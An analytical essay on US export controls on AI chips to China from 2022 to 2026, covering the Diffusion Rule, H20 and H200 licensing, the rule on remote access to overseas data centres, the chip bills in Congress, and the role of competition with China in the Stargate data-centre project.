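In December 2024 BIS targeted the industry China was building to replace American supplies. It restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Even a well-designed Chinese processor needs this memory to be useful for AI.

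A month later, in the last week of Biden's term, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out its three tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, which could buy chips largely freely.
- Tier 2 was everybody else, including Poland, Israel, India and Switzerland. BIS capped the chips that each country could import.
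- Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes, along with Macau, and the existing bans stayed in place there.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries subject to chip caps at about 120. BIS capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s. The Memphis data centre alone now has about thirty times that capacity. Companies and governments could get more chips by accepting security conditions.

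The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also restricted model weights for the first time, but only those of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. A ban on chips would achieve little if a Chinese laboratory could obtain the finished model. Companies had 120 days to prepare for most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced before the deadline that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

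### Military aims and the aim of a lead

BIS justified the 2022 rule on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that it was using AI to watch its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it didn't argue that the United States needed to lead in AI for its own sake.

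The government's later justifications kept the military reasons but put more emphasis on American leadership. In 2023 BIS described frontier AI models as dangerous in themselves because they could help design weapons and plan operations. It also cited a 2018 law in which Congress tied national security to American leadership in science and manufacturing. In December 2024 it complained that China's push for its own chip industry was a "detriment to the technology leadership of the United States and its allies". The Diffusion Rule's stated purpose was "to strengthen U.S. security and economic strength", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025).

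These texts are better evidence of what BIS could legally defend than of what officials privately wanted. The 2018 law directs BIS to restrict goods that could spread weapons of mass destruction, undermine US foreign policy (including the protection of human rights) or help military programmes that pose a threat. The reasons in the 2022 rule match that list closely, so an official who cared mostly about winning a race to AGI would still have had to write about missiles and surveillance.

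The two aims are also hard to tell apart in practice, because BIS pursued the military aim by restricting AI training in general. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older, Chinese-made chips. BIS accepted that some do, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. That would justify refusing chips to weapons laboratories, but the restrictions apply to every company in China, including makers of chatbots and shopping apps. The Cairo Review argues that the country's leading AI developers are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military.

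*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that American officials restricted chip exports to both civilian and military users in China because they could no longer tell them apart. Part of the difficulty is that the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system. Kot also points to China's political economy. Greater state control over private companies makes it easier to force them to share technology with the army, and closer cooperation between civilian and military industries makes a civilian advance more likely to end up in a weapon.

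Kot traces American policy from the 1990s, when the United States approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. That policy depended on knowing who the customer was. Under Xi Jinping, China pursued "military-civil fusion", a strategy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, and the United States moved from blocking particular buyers to restricting exports to the whole country. Kot treats this as a form of security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind.

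The account fits what officials said. In 2023 BIS said military-civil fusion made it much harder to identify purely civilian sales. Sullivan has written in Foreign Affairs that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". The account also partly answers the Cairo Review's objection, because officials who can't verify that a company is civilian may block chip sales to it even if it is.

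Kot acknowledges that a single case can't show how well the theory applies elsewhere. Growing hostility towards China could have made officials both more suspicious of Chinese companies and keener on sanctions, in which case the suspicion would explain less than it seems to. The theory also better explains why the ban covered the whole country than why Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, because a government could restrict every Chinese buyer and still let the limit rise as chips improved.

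### What moved the decision

Private statements would be the strongest evidence of why the Biden administration adopted the controls, but few are available. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that the administration built them "reportedly" in part to secure an AGI lead over China, but they are critics of the race narrative and don't quote an official. Transformer's account of Biden officials' beliefs about AGI and Axios's background conversations also suggest this motive, but they show what people were discussing, not why a particular rule was adopted. Sullivan later summed up the approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while keeping the rivalry from turning into conflict. He was publicly recalling a policy he was responsible for, and he didn't say which competition he meant.

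The order of events favours the military explanation for the first rule. BIS put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List in 2015 because it believed their machines contributed to nuclear weapons work, and it added more in 2019 and 2021 over military ties. In October 2019 it also listed police bureaus in Xinjiang for their part in the mass detention and surveillance of Uighurs. BIS therefore had both military and human rights concerns before it introduced the chip controls. The first rule also came out almost two months before ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were thinking about AGI. The former CSET staff may have been, so AGI could have influenced the people who drafted the rule even if the rest of the government did not share that motive. AGI is a more plausible motive for the 2023 rule, in which BIS wrote about frontier models directly.

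Commercial favouritism is a poor explanation, because the controls hurt American companies. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the disruption to Nvidia, other chip companies and toolmakers at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some analysts suspected a plan to hold back China's whole economy. Kot recounts that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen both denied this. Public denials are weak evidence, but the design of the rules supports this one. In 2023 BIS exempted chips for ordinary consumer devices below a TPP of 4,800, and said it hadn't meant to cover telecommunications equipment or older types of chip. A government trying to hold back Chinese industry would probably have restricted those products first.

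Human rights probably mattered less than military concerns. The 2022 chip restrictions applied to China alone, although other governments also use AI to monitor their citizens. BIS extended the restrictions to more countries in 2023, largely to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and it expected to approve licences for most of the added countries.

China's military programmes gave officials a reason to restrict some chips whether or not there was an AI race. The wish for a lead in AI better explains how far the restrictions went, because officials kept the limit fixed as the technology advanced and kept adding to the list of restricted goods. But wanting a lead doesn't necessarily lead to a ban, since Trump's officials later cited the same race as a reason to sell chips to China.

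The Diffusion Rule is the clearest sign that the aim had broadened. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop adversaries from getting around existing controls, and caps do limit how many chips a smuggler can divert through any one country. But smuggling doesn't fully explain why Switzerland or Poland should need American permission to build its own large data centre. The caps make more sense if officials also wanted the United States and its closest allies to decide where the world's most powerful AI would be built.

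## How can the same race justify selling chips to China?

The Trump administration inherited the chip controls in January 2025, and a year later it issued a rule that let Nvidia apply to sell China a chip with nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. Its officials still believed the US was in a race with China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said in October 2025 that he considered himself "a China hawk" and wanted to do everything possible to win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

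Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thought the United States would win if the whole world, including China, ran on American technology. Nvidia, which stood to earn billions from this approach, agreed. Anthropic, many members of Congress and eventually Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to win by denying China the computing power to catch up. The administration leaned towards selling for most of 2025 and 2026, then tightened the rules in November 2026, and its reasons often had little to do with AI.

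### Winning by selling

In a December 2025 radio interview, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, Hewitt (2025) asked Sacks why the government would let China buy Nvidia's previous generation of chips. Sacks answered that China could have only "lagging" chips, and that selling them would hurt Huawei, China's national champion. China is the world's second-largest market for chips. If Huawei has that market to itself, Sacks said, it will earn enough to expand production and then export cheap chips worldwide. Each chip Nvidia sells in China takes some of that revenue from Huawei.

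The other half of his case was about software. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming tools, and moving a program to another maker's chips takes work. Sacks expected China's several hundred thousand AI developers to stay with CUDA as long as they could get Nvidia chips. If they couldn't, he expected them to start writing for Huawei's chips, which would improve Huawei's software and could help it win more customers abroad.

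Lutnick made this argument more bluntly in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", but only the "fourth best" chip, Quartz reported. He wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build itself.

This approach revives the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, because a chip can be sold once newer ones outperform it. Sacks told Hewitt that it was bipartisan policy going back to the Biden administration, which is only partly right. Biden's officials did allow the H20, but they set a fixed limit. The H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory, is more than three times that limit and would have stayed banned however old it became.

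A ban still raises a serious worry about Huawei, because it gives the company a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that events have favoured supporters of tighter controls, but concedes that they have yet to answer this worry. The Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* argues that the sales won't hurt the American lead, because China is not getting Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H200.

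### Winning by denial

Opponents of the sales focus on compute, arguing that a chip in a Chinese data centre can improve Chinese models immediately, regardless of how the sale affects Huawei's finances. Dario Amodei told Axios that this was true even of older generations of chips.

Critics also doubt that making China dependent on American chips would work. Ian Bremmer writes for GZERO Media that China already depends on them, which is why people smuggle them, and is still spending heavily on its own industry. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, thinks the plan conflicts with Beijing's goal of ending its dependence on the United States. Sacks conceded much of this, saying that the Chinese government saw the same thing he did and would probably keep Nvidia's chips out to build up Huawei.

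If Beijing recognizes that the sales are meant to keep China dependent on American chips, it can buy them where it needs them most and stop once it no longer needs them. Dependence also gives Washington power only if it can threaten to cut off supplies. Washington had already cut off supplies in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, so any prudent Chinese company would keep a second supplier.

### What each side assumes about AGI and Huawei

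The two camps expect different things from AI. Sacks told Hewitt that AI was first and foremost "a consumer technology", that comparisons with nuclear weapons went too far, and that a chatbot was "like a better web search". Hewitt asked whether whoever made the breakthroughs first would gain an exponentially growing advantage. Sacks allowed that this was possible, then returned to business moats, app stores and developers. If Sacks is right, the country whose platforms everyone still uses in ten years will win, and the US can tolerate China having some older chips. Amodei expects AI to speed up AI research. If he is right, China's compute over the next two or three years matters far more than which tools its programmers prefer in 2035.

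Sacks's description of AI is less convincing now than when he gave it. Four months after the interview, Anthropic's Mythos was finding software flaws on its own, something search engines don't do. This makes it harder to treat the chips as parts for a consumer product, though it doesn't prove that a short lead can become permanent.

The camps also disagree about how quickly China can make good chips of its own. If Huawei will soon produce them in large numbers, a ban costs Nvidia its Chinese sales and barely delays China. If Huawei can't do so for years, imports give Chinese laboratories compute they could not get otherwise. Imports hurt Huawei only if it can make more chips than it sells. If it already sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 takes no revenue from it and adds to China's total supply.

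Officials who wanted to sell often spoke as if China had nearly caught up. Lutnick said the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own". Bessent, who also favored sales at the time, said in July 2025 that Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip". House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quoted his remark in a letter of protest to the Commerce Department. If Bessent was right, selling the H20 gave Chinese laboratories little they lacked. The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to the H200, which is far more powerful.

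Someone who thinks AGI is distant and Huawei is catching up fast should want to sell, while someone who thinks AGI is near and Huawei is catching up slowly should want a ban. The mixed cases are less clear. If AGI is near but Huawei is close behind, a ban would gain only months, but those months might be decisive.

### From the H20 to the H200

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a regulatory filing by Nvidia (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. In its next quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge because of the requirement, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use.

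The halt on H20 sales to China was supposed to last indefinitely, but it lasted three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on July 10, and by July 15 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had announced that they would resume sales. That day Sacks called the H20, which had not changed since April, a "deprecated chip", as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. The Democrats on the House China committee wrote that the administration either had misled the public about its reasons for the halt or was misleading it now.

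Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that Lutnick's word "addicted" angered officials in China, where people remember the British opium trade, and that the officials told developers not to buy the H20.

In December 2025 Trump went further, posting that Nvidia could ship the much stronger H200 to "approved customers in China" and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The main TPP limit in the earlier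 rules was 4,800.

The rule came with conditions:

- The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers needed.
- Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to American users.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment.

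BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

The rule doesn't mention the 25 per cent charge. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by a data-centre contractor, calls it a tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan that are tested in an American laboratory have to enter the country first, and the government can tax imports. The testing requirement may therefore have been useful for taxing the chips as well as for technical reasons.

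BIS justified the rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and leadership in AI, which could also have justified a ban. In its statement of purpose, BIS did not mention Huawei or keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, the two benefits that Sacks had claimed for the sales a month earlier. The cap and the priority for American customers fit the denial theory better, since BIS wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

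### 880,000 approvals and few deliveries

BIS's use of the new policy became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the bureau's licensing records. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications.

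An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the approved chips have at least as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, well over half the capacity of the Memphis data centre. In under six months, the Trump administration approved almost 18 times as much compute for China as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed Poland through 2027.

The US approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes work with the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Being on the list doesn't by itself bar a company from buying American chips, but these approvals are awkward for an administration that says it reviewed each sale for national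 security.

According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Reuters found in May that about ten companies had clearance but none had received a chip, and in July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in was one obstacle. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, though it still sold $2.4 billion of weaker chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. The records therefore show that Washington was willing to let China have a great deal of compute, but they show very little about how much arrived.

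### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. BIS had once advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything, so many lawyers thought the business was legal.

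The Trump administration made the gap worse. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement but did not produce one for 18 months. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in that time.

BIS issued the replacement on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H100s, or 0.05 per cent of the Memphis data centre.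 Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among several data centres, because BIS adds up their capacity. The rule also applies if an operator takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips are installed. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to pass them on to China. American companies building data centres there are exempt. BIS also exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use, which it did not consider the same kind of threat. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those to pre-approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

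The rule formally ended most of the Diffusion Rule, including its import caps and its controls on model weights. BIS also unexpectedly claimed that renting chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice.

Supporters had wanted such a rule well before November. In January, the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let the government control remote access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, Bessent pressed for action for months over Lutnick's resistance, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also favoured a tougher line. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi Jinping slowed the process.

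The Megaspeed affair explains the timing of the rule. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, and American agents had been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. On October 29 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was working for China. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. BIS issued the rule during those 11 days, on the day Trump left for a summit with Xi.

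Even the announcement showed the division inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the phrase as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

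### The chip bills in Congress

Supporters of denial had already tried to write their policy into law. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have given American customers first claim on AI chips that companies wanted to sell to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. Soon afterwards, the administration cleared the H200 for sale to China. BIS's January rule included a milder version, in which exporters themselves certify that American customers won't have to wait.

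In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three more measures to the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Bloomberg's Eastland describes the latest form of the measures.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. A version that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would instead have given Congress 30 days to block a licence by passing a joint resolution, Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. That power would have been weak against a president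 who wanted the sale, because presidents can veto such resolutions.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia's industry group had called tracking untested and possibly unworkable, but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install its own tracking software. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions, then impose them on foreign companies if the allies did not agree. An earlier draft banned servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened the provision so that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, could do this work with American permission.

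Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on December 3 to include all three bills in the defence package. As of December 4 Congress had not published the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the package and Trump has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump wants the military spending too much to refuse to sign. Republican leaders also have reason to hurry, because Democrats take over both chambers in January and could write tougher terms.

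The bills are a smaller defeat for the sellers than they look. The new ban covers Blackwell chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have, but still allows the case-by-case H200 sales he approved. The main change is that a future president could not offer China Blackwells in a deal without going back to Congress.

### What tipped the decisions

Sacks and Banks both wanted to beat China, so something else must explain why the government halted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, approved H200 sales in December and tightened the rules the following November.

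Trade is the best explanation for the H20's release. In June 2025, weeks before the reversal, Lutnick said that once China delivered rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). In July he linked the renewed H20 sales to a deal on those magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). His admission that the chip was released in exchange for magnets is unusually good evidence because it undercut the official case, in which the government had halted the H20 for fear of supercomputers.

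The US made a similar bargain that November. It suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The H200 decision followed a month later. The timing is consistent with the US wanting to keep the truce going, but it doesn't show that the chips were part of the deal.

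Lobbying probably mattered more for the H200. Phenomenal World notes that when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American chips. Huang then spent months pressing for sales. Freedom Bunker reports that in January 2026 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told the officials writing the H200 terms that he had met Trump and Huang and that "He wants this to go fast".

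The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies. This account comes from a committee summary of Teter's December testimony to Congress, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Nobody has shown that the department adopted the companies' edits. Nvidia also failed to prevent the H20 halt or the November rule, and it never won permission to sell Blackwells.

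The 25 per cent charge suggests that the government also wanted money. If the only aim were to take customers from Huawei, making American chips more expensive or less profitable would be counterproductive. Axios noted that an earlier version of the arrangement took cash from the American companies that were supposed to be winning the race. The Treasury can't have earned much, though, because so few H200s have been delivered.

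Some of the officials may have sincerely changed their minds. Bessent defended selling the H20 in 2025 and fought to stop the rental of far better chips in 2026. Those positions are compatible, and AI had become more capable in the meantime. When Trump described the dispute to reporters in November, however, he mentioned neither AGI nor Huawei. He said there were "two different views": one was that "you don't want to insult China", and the other was to get "down and dirty".

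The H20 would probably have gone back on sale even without the theory that sales would addict Chinese programmers to American technology, because Washington needed Chinese magnets. It is less clear that the H200 would have been sold without Sacks's argument, which let Trump do what Nvidia wanted and still claim to be winning the race. Supporters of the November rule had their theory ready for months, but it had no effect until the scandal made inaction more embarrassing than offending Xi.

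## What part did competition with China play in Stargate?

Stargate is a plan to increase America's supply of compute, while export controls limit China's. President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, alongside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. They presented it as a new company that would invest $500 billion in AI data centres. Stargate is a private venture that provides compute for one customer, OpenAI, although people often take it for a government programme because the president announced it.

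*Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025) named four initial shareholders: OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners said they would start spending $100 billion immediately and intended to reach $500 billion within four years.

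The $500 billion figure was partly meant to please the president. At the event, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, recalled that he had promised Trump $100 billion a month earlier, that Trump had replied "go for $200," and added, "Now I came back with $500" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025).

### What the government supplied

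The federal government was not among the shareholders, but it has helped Stargate and OpenAI's later projects in several ways:

- Trump endorsed the project and promised "emergency declarations" so that the companies could generate electricity at their own sites.
- In July 2025 he signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres.
- The Department of Energy offered land at a former uranium plant in Ohio, one of 16 federal sites it had picked out for AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. OpenAI has since agreed to rent a data centre there.
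- Japan is providing $33.3 billion for gas-fired power at the Ohio site under a trade agreement with the Trump administration.
- The government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to the Emirati company behind an overseas Stargate site.

State governments also decide whether to approve many of the power plants. The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas plant, and the state approved the developer's application for it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

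### The China argument at the launch

Trump told reporters at the launch that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors", and that he wanted AI to stay in the United States. He later said the money for Stargate and other new investments "normally would have gone to China or other countries". This can hardly be true of Stargate, because American export controls had kept the best AI chips out of China since 2022, so nobody could legally have built the same data centres there.

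The executives relied less on the argument about competition with China, and none of them mentioned the country when presenting the project. Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon", Sam Altman of OpenAI was glad that it would be built in America, and Oracle's Larry Ellison talked about health records and cancer vaccines. OpenAI didn't mention China in its written announcement either, though it promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect national security.

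OpenAI had been blunter in a policy paper earlier that month, which it updated in February as *AI in America* (2025). It called AI "a race America can and must win". It also warned that global funds held $175 billion to invest in AI projects, and that if the United States didn't attract this money, it would go to Chinese-backed projects and strengthen the Communist Party's influence.

The $175 billion was uncommitted money in infrastructure funds that invest in energy, telecommunications and utilities, according to a footnote in *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), where OpenAI first used the figure. The money was not reserved for AI, and the funds could have spent it on a Spanish wind farm or a Brazilian phone network. In September 2024 OpenAI still described it as waiting in "global infrastructure funds", but by January OpenAI was describing it as waiting for AI projects. OpenAI also insisted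 that there was "no third option" besides American-backed and Chinese-backed projects, without showing that any of these funds was considering a Chinese one. OpenAI estimated that one five-gigawatt data centre would cost $100 billion, so $175 billion would not have paid for two.

In November 2024, OpenAI warned that China was "building faster" and asked the US government for special zones with quicker permits, a law to expand power lines and pipelines, and "backstops", such as promises to buy electricity, that would make energy projects safer for private investors (OpenAI 2024). All of these would have helped OpenAI whether or not China had an AI industry.

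The China argument is much stronger when it is about electricity. In *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI pointed out that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. Meanwhile, American developers were struggling to connect to the grid. Cleanview reports that the wait in northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. If compute decides who leads in AI, and electricity limits compute, these delays put the United States at a disadvantage. But China's new capacity serves its whole economy, so the figure is weak evidence of how much China is building for AI.

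### Planned before Trump, and for customers

The name Stargate predates the venture. In March 2024, Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) described plans for a supercomputer of that name that would start up in 2028, and cited fast-growing demand for AI data centres as background.

Work at Abilene also began months before the election. Satellite images and other records in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* date the first land clearing to May 2024, and the developer, Crusoe (2025), says it began construction that June. Oracle originally planned to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. OpenAI would therefore have used the same buildings if Trump had lost.

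Ellison told reporters at the White House that the first data centres were already under construction. A few minutes later Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." Son may have been right about SoftBank's money or the size of the later plans, but he was wrong about Abilene. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that Altman timed the launch to take advantage of the political publicity.

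These dates rule out Trump's election as the cause of the project, but competition with China could still have been a cause, since OpenAI had been warning officials about Chinese AI since 2017. Commercial demand is enough to explain the building, though. By early 2025 OpenAI had more than 300 million users, and it needed compute to serve them and to train new models. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Ohio lease, it said it was contracting for capacity because of its training needs and "growing demand for our products". It also wanted to "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory", a position for which its closest rivals are American.

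Companies that had no part in the White House event have been just as eager to build. Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions* puts technology firms' US construction commitments at roughly $750 billion for 2026 alone, 50% more than Stargate's four-year goal.

The race with China doesn't seem to have swayed lenders either. After the launch, OpenAI scouted sites for its own data centres, but it would have had to pay a large premium to borrow the money. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information. If the government had truly considered Stargate a second Manhattan Project, the project would not have depended on Oracle's credit rating.

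### What the government would have done anyway

Trump would very likely have held the same ceremony without the China argument. At the event he also praised a $20 billion pledge from the property company DAMAC and claimed nearly $3 trillion in new investment, much of it unrelated to AI. He had a reason besides China to help with electricity too, since he had already declared a national energy emergency, which he described as a way to drill more and bring prices down.

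Officials gave more than one reason for the Ohio project. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said federal land would help "ensure the United States wins the AI race". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead credited the trade deal with Japan and talked about bringing industry back. Lutnick's reason would have been enough for the gas plants, because Japan had promised to invest $550 billion across America and needed projects to invest in.

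The race may have mattered more for the land. President Biden had also moved to open federal sites to very large data centres, as Just Security noted when Stargate was launched, so the idea did not depend on Trump. Both administrations believed that America had to stay ahead of China in AI, and they would probably have been less willing to set aside federal land for an ordinary commercial project, such as an online retailer's headquarters.

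### What stands in late 2026

The joint venture that Trump presented has built very little. By February 2026 it had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who would do what, and OpenAI made separate deals with each of the others instead.

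In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI (one gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 American homes), and the two companies agreed to share the cost of overruns. The deal with SoftBank took longer because both OpenAI and SoftBank wanted to own a site in Milam County, Texas. In January 2026 they each put $500 million into SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, which will build and own the data centre while OpenAI controls the design. CNA's *OpenAI, SoftBank invest $1 billion in SB Energy as Stargate buildout expands* still listed MGX among Stargate's major investors. "Stargate" is now mostly OpenAI's name for a group of data centres that other companies own.

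Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) identified seven American sites in April, with a combined plan of more than nine gigawatts.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Owner of the chips | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | Late 2028 |
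| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
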